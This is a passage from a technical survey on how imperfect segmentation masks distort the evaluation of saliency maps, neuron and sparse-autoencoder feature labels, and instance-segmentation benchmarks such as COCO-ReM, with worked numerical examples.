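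Somani and Prasad acknowledge that poor overlap can mean either a flawed method or a faithful picture of a biased model, yet they propose segmentation quality as a diagnostic for explanations. Their best result shows why this does not follow. They combined several methods' maps and used the brightest and darkest areas as prompts for SAM 2, a general-purpose segmentation model. The resulting masks reached an mIoU of 78.4% on Pascal VOC, against 79.4% for a model trained on full masks. Somani and Prasad attribute this result more to SAM 2's ability to correct the maps than to the maps themselves. A single bright spot on a cow's flank might be enough for SAM 2 to outline the cow, whatever the classifier had relied on.

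One could also train a classifier so that its maps cover whole objects. Somani and Prasad warn that this changes how the classifier makes its predictions, so the improved maps would explain a different model.

### Replacing boxes with masks

Kang, Anzaku and colleagues (2025), in *Token-Based Detection of Spurious Correlations in Vision Transformers*, measured reliance on the background by removing parts of the image. Their transformers cut each photograph into 196 patches. They left out one patch at a time and recorded how far the model's confidence in the correct class fell. Then they compared the patches outside and inside the object's bounding box, a rectangle drawn around it:

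average index = mean influence outside / mean influence inside

maximum index = largest influence outside / largest influence inside

An index above 1 means that the background had more influence than the object. On images that all three models classified correctly, the maximum index averaged between 0.35 and 0.68, depending on how the model was trained. It was much higher for a few classes, and for the model trained on labelled images in the usual way, it averaged 4.99 for space bars, 3.84 for hockey pucks and 3.35 for ping-pong balls. These objects are tiny, and in sports photographs the models often relied on the players. Other high values came from watermarks.

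Some of the problems came from the boxes themselves, which held a few plants in one photograph of rapeseed and the whole field in another. The researchers therefore repeated the analysis with segmentation masks for 12,419 images. The maximum index generally rose and the average index generally fell.

This can happen with a diagonal object, such as a pencil. Suppose its box contains eight patches. Four lie on the pencil, and removing each in turn lowers the confidence by 6, 5, 5 and 4 points. The other four are background, with influences of 7, 1, 0 and 0. The 188 patches outside the box have a mean influence of 0.5 and a maximum of 3.

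| Region treated as the object | Average index | Maximum index |
|---|---|---|
| Box | 0.5 / 3.5 = 0.14 | 3 / 7 = 0.43 |
| Mask | 0.53 / 5 = 0.11 | 7 / 6 = 1.17 |

The mask moves one influential background patch from "inside" to "outside", which raises the maximum index. It also removes three weak patches from the object's average, which lowers the average index. The model is the same in both rows, but by the maximum index it relies mainly on the object in the first row and mainly on the background in the second.

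Most of the real changes were smaller than 0.05, so the type of annotation usually mattered little. The choice of explanation method mattered far more. When Kang and colleagues computed the indices from Grad-CAM maps instead, the results for the conventionally trained model correlated only weakly with the originals (0.21 for the maximum index and 0.08 for the average index). Even with the same images and boxes, the two methods produced nearly unrelated results about which photographs the model recognised by their background.

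### Masks of what people consider important

An object mask gives a dog's paw the same weight as its face. To make a reference closer to an explanation, Mohseni, Block and Ragan (2021), in *Quantitative Evaluation of Machine Learning Explanations*, asked ten people per image to circle the areas that best represented the object. They then combined the answers into a graded mask that gives higher values to areas more people chose. In pictures of animals, people tended to choose the face.

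In a test using 100 photographs of cats and dogs, about 200 participants rated Grad-CAM maps from 1 to 10 on how well the AI was explaining the object. The maps' scores against the graded masks had a correlation of 0.428 with these ratings, compared with 0.268 for scores against the object masks. Squaring the correlations shows that the scores account for about 18% and 7% of the variation in ratings, respectively.

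Graded masks therefore predict people's opinions better, though still not well. But the participants could not know what the classifier had relied on, so they could only judge whether the map looked sensible. They also penalized maps more for missing part of the animal than for extending into the background, and nobody gave any map fewer than 3 points. Mohseni and colleagues acknowledge that their masks do not measure fidelity to the model.

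The graded masks are no improvement for a classifier that relies on the background. The researchers clipped every mask to the object's outline to remove drawing errors, which also removed any background that participants had circled on purpose. A faithful map of the pasture classifier would therefore still get no credit when scored against these masks.

### When a mask is the right reference

Masks are still useful for testing saliency maps that are meant to show where an object is, rather than to explain a classification. In ConceptAttention, for example, a user types "dog" and the map should show where the dog is in the picture, so the dog's outline tests the map directly. The main concerns are then the familiar ones about coarse edges, missing objects and thresholds. The same applies to maps used to cut out an object or to find a tumour for a doctor to examine.

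High overlap with the mask supports the claim "this is why the model answered 'dog'" only if there is also reason to think the model relied on the dog. Defenders of mask scores can reply that models usually rely on the object, so a method's average over thousands of images should still be informative. The patch-removal results give this reply some support, since the average maximum index was below 1 on correctly classified images.

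But the exceptions cluster in particular classes, such as pucks and ping-pong balls, so averaging over more photographs of pucks does not remove them. These are also the cases where people most need an explanation, because the model is doing something unexpected.

### Deletion and insertion tests

A deletion test needs no mask. The evaluator erases the pixels that the map ranks highest, a few at a time, and records the model's confidence after each step. If the map is faithful, the confidence should fall quickly. The score is the area under the confidence curve, so a lower score is better.

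| Share of pixels erased | 0% | 25% | 50% | 75% | 100% | Area |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Map of the grass | 0.9 | 0.3 | 0.1 | 0.1 | 0.1 | 0.25 |
| Map of the cow | 0.9 | 0.9 | 0.8 | 0.5 | 0.1 | 0.68 |

In these illustrative figures for the pasture classifier, the map of the grass scores better, as it should. An insertion test instead starts from a blank or blurred image and restores the highest-ranked pixels first, so a larger area under the curve is better.

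Both tests require choosing what replaces each erased pixel, such as black, grey, a blurred value or a value sampled from another image. Sarpong and Commey (2026), in *Local Additive Feature Attribution*, argue that every attribution method makes such assumptions and that researchers should report them. The choice can matter a good deal, as the choice of neutral input did for Geiger and colleagues' chest X-rays.

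An image full of grey holes is also unlike anything the model saw in training. Kang and colleagues give examples from ResNet-50, a convolutional network, which classified a partly masked corgi as a doormat and a partly masked brambling, a small bird, as a crossword puzzle. A fall in confidence may therefore come from the holes rather than the missing evidence. Transformers can partly avoid this problem because they can leave patches out entirely, and they still classified the masked examples correctly. Removing one patch at a time can also miss duplicated evidence. If a photograph contains two identical watermarks and either is enough for the model, removing one changes nothing, so both seem unimportant.

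Researchers can also retrain the model on damaged images so that the holes become familiar. But this takes time, and they are then testing a new model.

The shape of the erased area can affect the result too. When Shahbodaghkhan and colleagues combined maps from two layers, the maps peaked inside brain tumours more often (43.3% of the time, up from 25.8%). The insertion score stayed at about 0.85, but the deletion score worsened from 0.45 to 0.51. They attribute this to the finer map, which erases scattered pixels and so damages the scan less than a solid hole would. They also consider deletion least trustworthy on medical images. This is plausible, but they have an interest in discounting a test on which their method did badly.

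*Toward Faithful Segmentation Attribution via Benchmarking and Dual-Evidence Fusion* (Sakib, Aranya and colleagues, 2026) found that insertion tends to favour broad maps. The paper's deletion test is circular, because the best-scoring method covers squares of the image and measures the drop in confidence, which is almost the same operation as the test. The comparison in which Kang and colleagues' patch removal beat Grad-CAM is circular in the same way.

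Sakib and colleagues study explanations of segmentation models, and they bring the mask back in through a measure of "leakage". They erase the highest-ranked fifth of the pixels inside the object and, separately, the highest-ranked fifth outside it:

leakage = drop from erasing outside / drop from erasing inside

The leakage formula uses the absolute size of each drop in confidence, and lower leakage counts as better. Suppose a model uses the surrounding water to segment a boat. One map correctly ranks the most important water pixels above the rest of the background. Erasing its top background pixels lowers the model's confidence by 40%, and erasing its top boat pixels lowers it by 50%, so its leakage is 40/50, or 0.8. A second map ranks the boat pixels identically but the background pixels at random. Erasing its top background pixels lowers confidence by only 10%, so its leakage is 0.2,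 which is the better score even though the map is less faithful.

### Grids of several images

Another way to avoid outlines is to combine several photographs into a grid. *Classification Metrics for Image Explanations* (Fresz, Loercher and Huber, 2024) builds on an earlier test that arranges four photographs in a square, two of the target class and two of other classes. The evaluator runs the explanation method for the target class and computes the share of positive importance that falls on the two photographs of that class. A random map scores about 0.5. The test needs only the photographs' labels, so drawing errors cannot affect it.

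It also scores explanations of the pasture classifier more fairly. In a grid of two cows and two sports cars, the grass is in the cow photographs, so a map that faithfully highlights the grass scores 1. Fresz and colleagues list this as a weakness, because a high score can hide a bias that a person would notice. It is a weakness when testing the model, but the high score is correct when testing the explanation method.

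The test is unreliable when the other photographs contain the same evidence. If horses on grass replace the sports cars, a faithful map of the pasture classifier spreads over all four photographs and scores about 0.5, the same as a random map. Scores in the study were lower for grids of two similar breeds of mountain dog than for cats and sports cars. A low score can again come from the model or from the explanation method. In a variant of the test, researchers gave the network a separate output for each photograph, so that evidence in one could not affect the output for another. Any importance on the wrong photograph is then definitely a mistake, but the network is no longer the one people use.

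The grid is also a very coarse reference. Fresz and colleagues point out that a map gets a perfect score if it puts all its weight on one pixel of a correct photograph. A map that stays within the cow photograph gets the same score whether it highlights the cow, the grass or a watermark.

The rankings it produces are fairly consistent. The researchers used Krippendorff's alpha to check whether the explanation methods ranked in the same order on different grids. With ResNet-50, alpha was 0.88 for cats and sports cars and 0.71 for ImageNet as a whole. It stayed below 0.6 with VGG-11, a smaller network, so a ranking from one network may not hold for another.

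### Scenes with the evidence set by design

Researchers can also generate images in which they decide what matters. CLEVR-XAI, a benchmark by Arras and colleagues, pairs computer-generated scenes of simple shapes with questions about them. The rendering software supplies the masks, so they have no drawing errors. FunnyBirds, which Hesse, Schaub-Meyer and Roth published in 2023, uses cartoon birds made of separate parts. Researchers can render the same bird again without its beak, so the image has no grey hole where the beak was.

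However, the design determines only which parts of the image are enough to give the right answer, and the model may use others. Baniecki and colleagues warn of this problem with synthetic data, citing experiments in which networks ignored the features that researchers had planted.

The coloured digits show how hard it is to be sure which evidence a model used. The classifier trained on matching colours could have ignored the digits, but it was still right 46.1% of the time when the colours were random. Guessing would give about 10%, so it must have learned something about the digits. A mask of the coloured square would have been a good but incomplete reference for this model.

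The classifier trained on random colours had no useful evidence except the digit, but its saliency map peaked on the digit in only 69.9% of images. Some of the other peaks are probably errors by the method, but some may be correct. A 3 differs from an 8 partly in the empty space on its left, where an 8 has ink. A mask of the digit marks only the ink, so a map that peaks in that space counts as a miss.

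## Naming a model's internal features by their overlap with labelled masks

Researchers also use masks to work out what a single neuron in a network responds to. They run the network on images with labelled masks, record where the neuron is active, and name it after the label whose masks overlap most with those places. Errors in the labels can change the neuron's name as well as its overlap score.

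### Network Dissection

Bau, Zhou and colleagues introduced the standard procedure in *Network Dissection* (2017). They studied convolutional networks, in which each neuron (strictly, each channel) produces a small map of activations across the image. For labels, they merged five datasets, including ADE20K, into one called Broden. Its 1,197 concepts are scenes, objects, parts, materials, textures and colours. A single pixel can be labelled "cat", "leg" and "black" at once.

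For each neuron, the procedure has five steps:

1. Run the network on every image in Broden and collect the neuron's activations at every position.
2. Find the value that only the top 0.5% of these activations exceed.
3. Enlarge each activation map to the size of the image by bilinear interpolation and mark the pixels that reach that value.
4. Compute the IoU of the marked pixels with each concept's masks, pooled over all images. Skip images that have no labels of the concept's category. A wheel is a part, for example, so images without any part labels do not count.
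5. Name the neuron after the concept with the highest IoU, as long as it is above 0.04.

Step 2 makes high scores almost impossible for large things, so the threshold of 0.04 is stricter than it looks. If a concept covers 5% of all pixels and a neuron marks 0.5%, all of them inside the concept's masks, the IoU is only 0.5 / 5 = 0.10. If the concept covers more than 12.5% of the pixels, no neuron that marks 0.5% can reach 0.04.

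With so many labels available, some neurons will match one by luck. Bau and colleagues tested whether luck explained the matches by randomly mixing the 256 neurons of one layer, which keeps all the layer's information but distributes it differently across the neurons. The number of distinct concepts that matched a neuron fell by 80%, so luck cannot explain most of the original matches.

Bau and colleagues also asked people whether the names fitted. In the last convolutional layer of AlexNet, an early image classifier, raters found 71% of the names descriptive, compared with 91% of names that people had written. In the first layer, the figures were 37% and 82%. They explain that Broden had too few colour and texture labels suited to the simple patterns that early layers detect.

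*Artificial Neural Nets and the Representation of Human Concepts* (2023) reports that only a small fraction of neurons had an overlap score above 0.04 with any concept, even in ResNet, which had the most matches. Only about a quarter of the concepts matched any neuron. The paper also argues that a match does not show whether the network uses the neuron to recognise that concept, which is again the problem of faithfulness.

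### Concepts without a label

Bau and colleagues acknowledge that a neuron will score badly if it detects something absent from Broden, however obvious that thing is to a person. The neuron may also get the name of something else. La Rosa and Gilpin (2025), in *Open Vocabulary Compositional Explanations for Neuron Alignment*, found a neuron that seemed to respond to shop windows. ADE20K has no such label, so the neuron was named after trade names and brand names, with an IoU of 0.093. The IoU rose once they added the missing concepts.

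They could do this easily because a segmentation model generated their masks from a list of words. With human masks, someone would have had to go back through the photographs and outline every shop window.

A badly chosen set of labels can produce stranger names. When La Rosa and Gilpin used ADE20K to name the neurons of a network trained only to tell bird species apart, one of the best matches was "pool table", with an IoU of 0.328. The neuron did respond to pool tables in those photographs, but we learn little from this about how it responds to birds.

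### Wheels that nobody outlined

Suppose a set of images contains ten wheels of equal size, and annotators outlined only six. A feature that covers all ten wheels exactly gets an IoU of 6 / 10 = 0.60, because the four unlabelled wheels count as false positives. This is the highest possible score for a feature that covers every wheel.

The table compares it with two worse features. The dinner plates are the same size as the wheels.

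| Feature covers | IoU with 6 wheels labelled | IoU with all 10 labelled |
|---|---|---|
| All 10 wheels | 6/10 = 0.60 | 10/10 = 1 |
| The 6 labelled wheels and 3 dinner plates | 6/9 = 0.67 | 6/13 = 0.46 |
| The 6 labelled wheels only | 6/6 = 1 | 6/10 = 0.60 |

When labels are incomplete, a feature that confuses plates with wheels can score higher than the correct one. Such gaps are common, since about a quarter of the objects outlined in LVIS have no counterpart in COCO. Skipping images without part labels does not help if an annotator outlined one wheel of a car and forgot another.

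Network Dissection is less sensitive to missing labels than this example suggests, because it marks so few pixels. If each of the ten wheels covers 100 pixels and a neuron marks five pixels on each wheel, its IoU is 50 / 1,000 = 0.050 with complete labels and 30 / 620 = 0.048 with only six wheels labelled. The strict threshold already keeps the score so low that the four unlabelled wheels barely change it. Missing labels matter much more for features that cover whole objects.

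### Labels that are too narrow or too broad

In *Evaluating Neuron Explanations*, Oikarinen, Yan and Weng (2025) give the example of a neuron that responds to pets. They test it on six pictures: two of dogs and one each of a cat, a bear, a monkey and a flamingo. The neuron is active for the dogs and the cat. They compute IoU by counting images instead of pixels.

| Name | IoU |
|---|---|
| Dog | 2/3 = 0.67 |
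| Cat | 1/3 = 0.33 |
| Pet | 3/3 = 1 |
| Animal | 3/6 = 0.50 |

If the dataset has no label for "pet", a neuron that responds to both dogs and cats is named "dog" with a fairly high score, and its response to cats looks like a mistake. A feature can also be narrower than any label. A feature that responds only to the hubs of wheels, which might fill 30% of each wheel, has an IoU of 0.30 with "wheel" even if it detects every hub.

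Naming features from whole images has a similar problem. In *Local-Global Sparse Autoencoders for Multiscale Interpretability in Vision Models*, Benou and Riklin Raviv (2026) point out that a feature for licence plates can be named "car", since the plates nearly always appear on cars. To avoid this, they compare features with labels patch by patch.

### Combining labels

Mu and Andreas (2020), in *Compositional Explanations of Neurons*, allowed names that join several labels with AND, OR and NOT. The pets neuron could then be named "dog OR cat", with an IoU of 1. There are too many possible formulas to try them all, so the search starts with the best single labels. It adds one more label to each, keeps the ten formulas with the highest IoU, and repeats.

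Describing 512 neurons in a scene-recognition network with formulas of up to ten labels, instead of single labels, raised their mean IoU from 0.059 to 0.099. One neuron named "bullring" turned out to respond to sports fields in general, except football fields, and its IoU rose from 0.05 to 0.17 with the longer description.

Combining labels helps when the dataset contains the relevant labels. One neuron was named "cradle OR autobus OR fire escape", but Mu and Andreas could see that it detected vertical rails, which have no label in Broden. They inspected 128 neurons by hand and judged that 69% had learned a meaningful combination, while 31% responded to at least some unrelated things.

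*Towards a fuller understanding of neurons with Clustered Compositional Explanations* (La Rosa, Gilpin and Capobianco, 2023) warns that longer formulas can raise IoU artificially. Suppose a neuron marks 100 pixels and a label covers 120, with 10 pixels in common. The IoU is 10 / 210 = 0.048. Using OR to add a second label that covers 22 other pixels raises the IoU to 12 / 230 = 0.052, even though the neuron marked only 2 of those 22. When the score is this low, almost any label with a little overlap will improve it.

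They also found that names change with the activation threshold, so they divided each neuron's activations into five ranges and named each range separately. In *Guaranteed Optimal Compositional Explanations for Neurons*, La Rosa and Gilpin (2025) found that when labels overlap, 10% to 40% of the formulas that the usual search returns as names are not the best available.

The source of the masks also affects the names neurons receive. In their open-vocabulary study, La Rosa and Gilpin named the same neurons twice on ADE20K, once with human masks and once with masks from a segmentation model. In the highest activation range, the average IoU was 0.070 with human masks and 0.079 with the model's, but the two sets of names had only 56% of their labels in common. Some differences were trivial, such as "CD player" versus "video player". In other cases, neither set of labels included a word for what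 the neuron detected.

A hundred people then rated how well the names fitted on a scale from 1 to 5, and both sets averaged 3.53. Similar averages can therefore hide many disagreements about individual neurons.

### Sanity checks for the scores

Oikarinen and colleagues ran two tests on 18 measures that researchers use to grade names for neurons. In the first, they deleted half of the correct concept's labels at random, which imitates a name that is too narrow. In the second, they doubled the number of labels by adding random ones, which imitates a name that is too broad. A good measure should give a lower score in both tests.

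Only five measures passed, including IoU and F1. IoU fell for 94% of neurons in the first test and nearly all in the second. In another test, on neurons whose function was already known, correlation was better than IoU at scoring correct names above incorrect ones, probably because it does not reduce activations to on or off.

The first test also shows why IoU is vulnerable to incomplete annotation. Deleting half the labels from a perfect match lowers the IoU from 1 to 0.5. The drop is useful if the labels are complete, because it means the name is wrong. But the same drop occurs if the name is right and annotators skipped half the objects.

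One could instead measure the share of labelled examples on which the neuron is active. The feature that finds all ten wheels would then score 6 / 6, even though the annotators labelled only six. But this measure failed the first test, because it also gives "dog" a perfect score for the pets neuron. A measure that doesn't penalize activity outside the labels will tend to accept names that are too narrow. Someone therefore has to look at the false alarms to see whether they are unlabelled wheels.

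### Sparse autoencoders

Neurons that respond to several unrelated things are hard to name, so many researchers now study the features of sparse autoencoders instead. A sparse autoencoder is a small network that learns to rewrite another model's activations as a combination of features. It has many features, but only a few are active at a time, and each is meant to correspond to one concept.

Nobody chooses the features in advance, so they need not match any dataset's labels. *Sparse Autoencoders for Scientifically Rigorous Interpretation of Vision Models* (Stevens, Chao and colleagues, 2025) describes a feature in CLIP that responds to Brazil, including its flag, views of Rio de Janeiro and the pavement pattern at Copacabana. Another responds to car and plane crashes, even in cartoons. Annotators who outline objects would give these things unrelated labels, if they outlined them at all.

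Sparse features can also be finer than a label. Mencattini, Nikolaou and colleagues (2026), in *The Independence Prior of SAEs Fragments Visual Concepts*, describe features that cover an object only in pieces, with other features filling the holes. They attribute this partly to the training method, which treats neighbouring patches as unrelated. Their alternative encourages neighbours to share features and produces more solid regions, but reproduces fine detail less accurately. Solid regions should overlap better with masks, though some of that improvement may come from smoothing rather than better concepts.

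Researchers can avoid many of these difficulties by starting from the labels and looking for a feature to match each one. Benou and Riklin Raviv did this with masks of animal and object parts, choosing the best match for each part from 8,192 features. They note that only some of the features correspond to the dataset's labels, so researchers who find good matches for the parts still learn little about the remaining features.

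### Testing sparse features against annotations

In *Evaluating the Interpretability of Sparse Autoencoders with Concept Annotations* (2026), Klotz, Dantas and colleagues tested four types of sparse autoencoder, each with 128 to 4,096 features, on activations from the vision models CLIP and DINOv2. For concepts, they used COCO's 80 object categories and 312 attributes from CUB, a set of bird photographs with labels such as "striped breast".

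One study used labels for whole images instead of masks. A feature counts as active or inactive in each image, and F1 (the Dice formula counted over images instead of pixels) measures how well this matches the label. Missed objects matter less this way, because an image with nine labelled bananas and one unlabelled banana still counts as a banana image. But whole-image labels don't record where the object is. The feature that best matched "sports ball" was most active on four tennis pictures, one of which had neither a visible ball nor the label.

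One concept may be spread over several features, so Klotz and colleagues also matched each label with a group of up to three features. Their search picks the feature that fits best, removes the images it accounts for, and then picks another to cover the rest. Groups consistently matched the labels better than single features did. A larger set of features is more likely to contain a match by chance, so the researchers subtracted the score of an untrained autoencoder of the same size.

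They then checked the matches by editing images. An image generator changed one attribute of a bird or removed one kind of object, which gave 2,933 pairs of bird images and 2,534 pairs of COCO images after checks. If a group of features really represents "striped breast", it should switch on when the stripes appear. The score is

(net share of pairs in which the added concept's features switch on) + (net share in which the removed concept's features switch off)

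If these shares are 0.5 and 0.3, the score is 0.8. For COCO, where the edits only remove objects, the first term is zero. Untrained autoencoders and random activations scored close to zero.

Larger autoencoders often matched the labels better but responded less reliably to the edits. In one common type of autoencoder, the match with bird attributes improved up to 2,048 features, while the response to edits peaked early and then fell sharply. Klotz and colleagues recommend moderate sizes. Features matched to attributes that the edit was supposed to leave alone still switched on or off 21% of the time on birds and 12% on COCO. The image generator may have caused some of this switching, since people rejected about one in ten bird pairs in a sample that had passed the automatic check.

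Klotz and colleagues call dependence on annotations the main limitation of their method. They write that match quality is "directly bounded by annotation completeness" and that concepts without labels cannot be matched. The editing test has the same weakness, because it uses features selected with those labels. They do not estimate how many points incomplete labels take off the score, but they give examples. For "orange upperparts", three of the four images that activated the features most showed orange birds without the label, because the orange was on the underside. The features apparently represented "orange bird", a broader concept than any of the attributes. For "striped breast", one of the top images showed stripes but had the wrong label.

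Label errors probably do not explain all of the shortfall. Klotz and colleagues also trained a simple classifier for each bird attribute on the same CLIP activations, and these classifiers matched the same labels much better than the sparse features did. The activations therefore contain attribute information that the matched features do not capture. However, the classifiers were trained on the annotators' labels and could have learned the annotators' labelling habits, which would exaggerate the gap.

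## What happens to scores and rankings when the masks are redrawn

A model that has learned the annotators' habits scores higher whenever the same annotators labeled the test data. With segmentation masks, this can rank a worse model above a better one.

Suppose an object covers 1,000 pixels and surrounds a 100-pixel hole, which the annotator filled in, so the reference mask covers 1,100 pixels. Model A marks exactly the object's 1,000 pixels. Model B fills the hole and misses 40 pixels of the object.

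| | IoU with the annotator's mask | IoU with the correct mask |
|---|---|---|
| Model A | 1,000 / 1,100 = 0.91 | 1,000 / 1,000 = 1.00 |
| Model B | 1,060 / 1,100 = 0.96 | 960 / 1,100 = 0.87 |

Model B is 13 points worse but scores 5 points higher. It would stay ahead until it missed 100 pixels of the object, the number of pixels in the hole. Model B could be a detector that learned from filled masks or a saliency map too coarse to show the hole.

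Suppose instead that the annotator makes an error neither model shares, leaving the hole open but including 100 pixels of background beside the object. Model A again scores 1,000 / 1,100 = 0.91, and Model B scores 960 / 1,200 = 0.80. Both lose points, but the order stays the same. Such errors can still swap two nearly tied models, especially on a small test set, but unlike with filled holes, their effect on the order shrinks as the number of images grows.

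To find out whether a real benchmark has this problem, researchers have to redraw its masks and score the same models twice.

### How COCO-ReM was made

Singh and colleagues did this for COCO. They judged that redrawing every mask with a paintbrush and eraser would cost too much, so they relied on SAM 1, the model that turns clicks or boxes into outlines. COCO-ReM (for "refined masks") took three stages:

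1. **Redraw the edges.** They gave SAM a box around each COCO mask, enlarged at random by up to 10 pixels on each side. They then picked two random points where SAM's mask and COCO's disagreed, and told SAM whether each point lay on the object according to COCO. COCO is often wrong near an edge, so they ran this ten times per object and took a majority vote at each pixel. They looked at every mask in the validation set, found nearly 900 poor ones, and redid those by clicking on the object themselves until SAM's outline fitted.
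2. **Add missing objects.** Where LVIS, the more careful set of masks for the same photographs, had more objects of a category in an image than COCO did, they replaced all of COCO's masks for that category with LVIS's. They also ran detectors trained on LVIS, inspected about 2,500 confident predictions, and kept 1,056.
3. **Fix the labels.** They kept one mask from each pair of duplicates and marked about 100 remaining groups of objects as crowds.

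The finished validation set has 40,689 masks, of which 33,498 started as COCO masks, 6,135 as LVIS masks and 1,056 as predictions. SAM refined all of them. The training set has more than a million masks, so it went through only the automatic steps.

### Fifty detectors scored twice

Singh and colleagues then tested fifty published detectors, all trained on COCO's original masks, on both versions of the validation set. All fifty had a higher Mask AP on COCO-ReM. The weakest gained 2.0 points, from 37.1 to 39.1, and the strongest gained 7.7, from 52.0 to 59.7.

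The gain depends on how closely a prediction has to match. For the strongest detector, average precision at three IoU thresholds was:

| IoU threshold | Original COCO | COCO-ReM |
|---|---|---|
| 0.50 | 76.8 | 77.0 |
| 0.75 | 57.2 | 64.1 |
| 0.95 | 4.6 | 17.5 |

The detector finds objects about equally well by either set of masks. The old masks mainly reduce the credit it gets for accurate edges, so they lower the score of a detector with blurry edges less.

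This explains why the ranking changed. Region-based detectors, such as ViTDet, predict a box and then a mask inside it. Query-based detectors, such as Mask2Former and OneFormer, start from a set of learned vectors and turn each one into a mask by comparing it with the whole image. Query-based detectors gained more. Five of the strongest detectors show the pattern:

| Detector | Type | Original COCO | COCO-ReM |
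|---|---|---|---|
| OneFormer (InternImage-H) | Query | 52.0 | 59.7 |
| Cascade ViTDet-H | Region | 51.0 | 56.7 |
| Cascade ViTDet-L | Region | 50.0 | 55.4 |
| Mask2Former (Swin-L) | Query | 49.7 | 56.4 |
| OneFormer (DiNAT-L) | Query | 49.2 | 56.5 |

ViTDet-L drops from third to last of these five. ViTDet-H stays second, so the query-based detectors did not all overtake the region-based ones. Where two models swapped order, the gap between them on the original masks was also small, never much more than one point.

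The detectors in the table differ in size and training as well as type. A fairer comparison uses two with the same backbone (Swin-B, the part of the network that extracts image features), the same pre-training and the same number of passes through COCO. The query-based detector led by 1.4 points on the original masks (47.6 to 46.2) and by 3.2 points on COCO-ReM (53.7 to 50.5). Someone using the original masks to decide whether to adopt the query-based design would have seen less than half of the lead measured on COCO-ReM.

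### Does COCO-ReM favour detectors that resemble SAM?

Singh and colleagues also scored four strong detectors on intermediate versions of the masks. The average Mask AP rose from 49.6 on the original masks to 57.3 after SAM redrew the edges, with the number of objects unchanged. It fell to 55.6 when they added the LVIS objects and was 55.5 on the final version. They attribute the fall to the larger test set, since AP tends to be higher on smaller ones. The added objects were probably also harder to detect, because many were single bananas or books that COCO's annotators had grouped together.

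The whole gain therefore comes from the step in which SAM drew the outlines. If SAM draws outlines in a particular style and query-based detectors share it, COCO-ReM has replaced one shared bias with another.

This worry has some basis. SAM's decoder, like Mask2Former's, compares learned vectors with features of the whole image. The manual check also would not have caught a difference in style, such as an outline that was a pixel too smooth all the way round, because the researchers were looking for masks that were clearly poor or missed part of the object.

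On the other hand, SAM's image encoder is a plain vision transformer, the same design that ViTDet uses, so any similarity to SAM could have helped the region-based detectors too. Those detectors may also have gained less for a simpler reason. They commonly predict each mask on a grid of 28 × 28 cells and stretch it to fit the box, which blurs the edges of large objects. Blurred edges would score worse against any reference with accurate edges, whether a person or a model drew it.

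Singh and colleagues also cite a study in which people consistently rated SAM's masks above ViTDet's, even though ViTDet scored higher on COCO. This suggests that COCO scores no longer matched human judgement, but SAM's own developers ran the study, and it did not cover Mask2Former. For Mask2Former, Singh and colleagues rely on a few example images in which its masks look sharper than ViTDet's.

All fifty detectors scored higher on the new masks even though they had trained on the old ones, which also counts in favour of COCO-ReM. Any quirks they had learned from the old masks should have raised their scores on those masks and lowered them on the new ones. On balance, the query-based detectors probably do predict more accurate edges than their COCO scores suggested. The size of their advantage is less certain, and ranking the same detectors on a few thousand masks drawn by hand without SAM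 would help to measure it.

A ViTDet-B trained on COCO-ReM's masks nearly matched a ViTDet-L, a model about three times its size, trained on the original masks. But SAM had refined both the training and test masks, so the smaller model may have scored well partly because it learned to draw masks the way SAM does.

### Each set of masks favours the models trained on it

Kimhi and colleagues measured this home advantage with masks that no version of SAM had touched. They trained the same detector twice on 5,000 COCO photographs, once with COCO's original masks and once with a reference set based on LVIS. Then they scored both detectors on 2,000 other photographs, against both kinds of masks, and repeated the experiment with two other backbones. The scores are Mask AP:

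| Backbone | Trained on | Scored on LVIS-based masks | Scored on original COCO masks |
|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50 | LVIS-based masks | 30.89 | 28.31 |
| | Original COCO masks | 30.45 | 29.83 |
| ConvNeXt-Tiny | LVIS-based masks | 31.26 | 28.76 |
| | Original COCO masks | 30.69 | 30.22 |
| Swin-Tiny | LVIS-based masks | 31.34 | 28.71 |
| | Original COCO masks | 30.94 | 30.59 |

The detector trained on LVIS-based masks outscores the one trained on COCO's masks when both are tested on LVIS-based masks, but the ranking reverses when they are tested on COCO's. This happens with all three backbones and with both Mask AP and Boundary AP. Kimhi and colleagues call it the "Noisy Validation Illusion". A researcher with only COCO's validation masks would conclude that the more careful training masks had made the detector worse.

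The leads on the LVIS-based masks are only 0.40 to 0.57 points. When Kimhi and colleagues repeated the training on COCO's masks with three random seeds, the scores had a standard deviation of 0.26. If two equally good training methods each varied that much, the difference between one run of each would have a standard deviation of about 0.37, so a lead of 0.44 could easily be luck. The agreement across all three backbones is more convincing. The leads on COCO's own masks are 1.5 to 1.9 points, too large to attribute to luck.

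The change in order is better evidence than either lead alone. With ResNet-50, switching the reference masks takes one detector from 0.44 points ahead of the other to 1.52 points behind, a shift of 1.96 points. With the other two backbones, the shifts are 2.03 and 2.28 points. Random variation in training cannot explain these shifts, because the same trained detectors are scored against both sets of masks.

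A full swap may well have a larger effect. Kimhi and colleagues kept COCO's mask wherever LVIS had no verified one, so 52.9% of the masks in the LVIS-based training set are the same as in the COCO set.

However, the experiment does not show which masks are more accurate. Models trained on a dataset's masks score higher than the others when tested on that dataset, so someone who trusted COCO could read the same table as evidence against LVIS. The reason to trust LVIS more comes from a separate comparison, in which its outlines were closer than COCO's to the ones experts drew in professional software.

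A model trained on a benchmark's own training masks can learn how the annotators treat holes, shadows and overlapping objects. This advantage complicates comparisons with models trained on other data. On COCO, it was about as large as the improvement that many papers report for a new method.

### A ranking that stayed the same

In other cases the choice of reference hardly matters. *Grounding Image Composition with Label-Conditioned Visual Evidence* (Dadras, Lin and colleagues, 2026) studied photographs with labels for how the picture is arranged, such as "diagonal" or "rule of thirds". For each of 1,327 photograph-label pairs, three experts in art or design marked the regions that explained why the label applied.

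The experts often chose different regions. In a picture with a strong horizon, one might mark the sky and another the ground. The average Dice score between pairs of experts' masks was only 0.74. Dadras and colleagues therefore also built two combined references. One is a majority vote at each pixel. The other takes the same vote after inverting any mask that agrees better with the first expert's when inverted, so that "sky" and "ground" count as the same answer.

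They scored eight methods against all five references. The table gives Dice scores for the three individual experts and the plain majority vote:

| Method | Expert 1 | Expert 2 | Expert 3 | Majority |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Best choice of up to three SAM 2.1 regions, with the answer known | 0.674 | 0.695 | 0.669 | 0.679 |
| SegFormer (trained on masks) | 0.632 | 0.648 | 0.642 | 0.662 |
| U-Net, given the label | 0.565 | 0.577 | 0.587 | 0.587 |
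| U-Net, not given the label | 0.466 | 0.455 | 0.495 | 0.482 |
| Average mask for the label | 0.443 | 0.447 | 0.444 | 0.451 |
| SAM 2.1 regions nearest that average | 0.396 | 0.424 | 0.401 | 0.413 |
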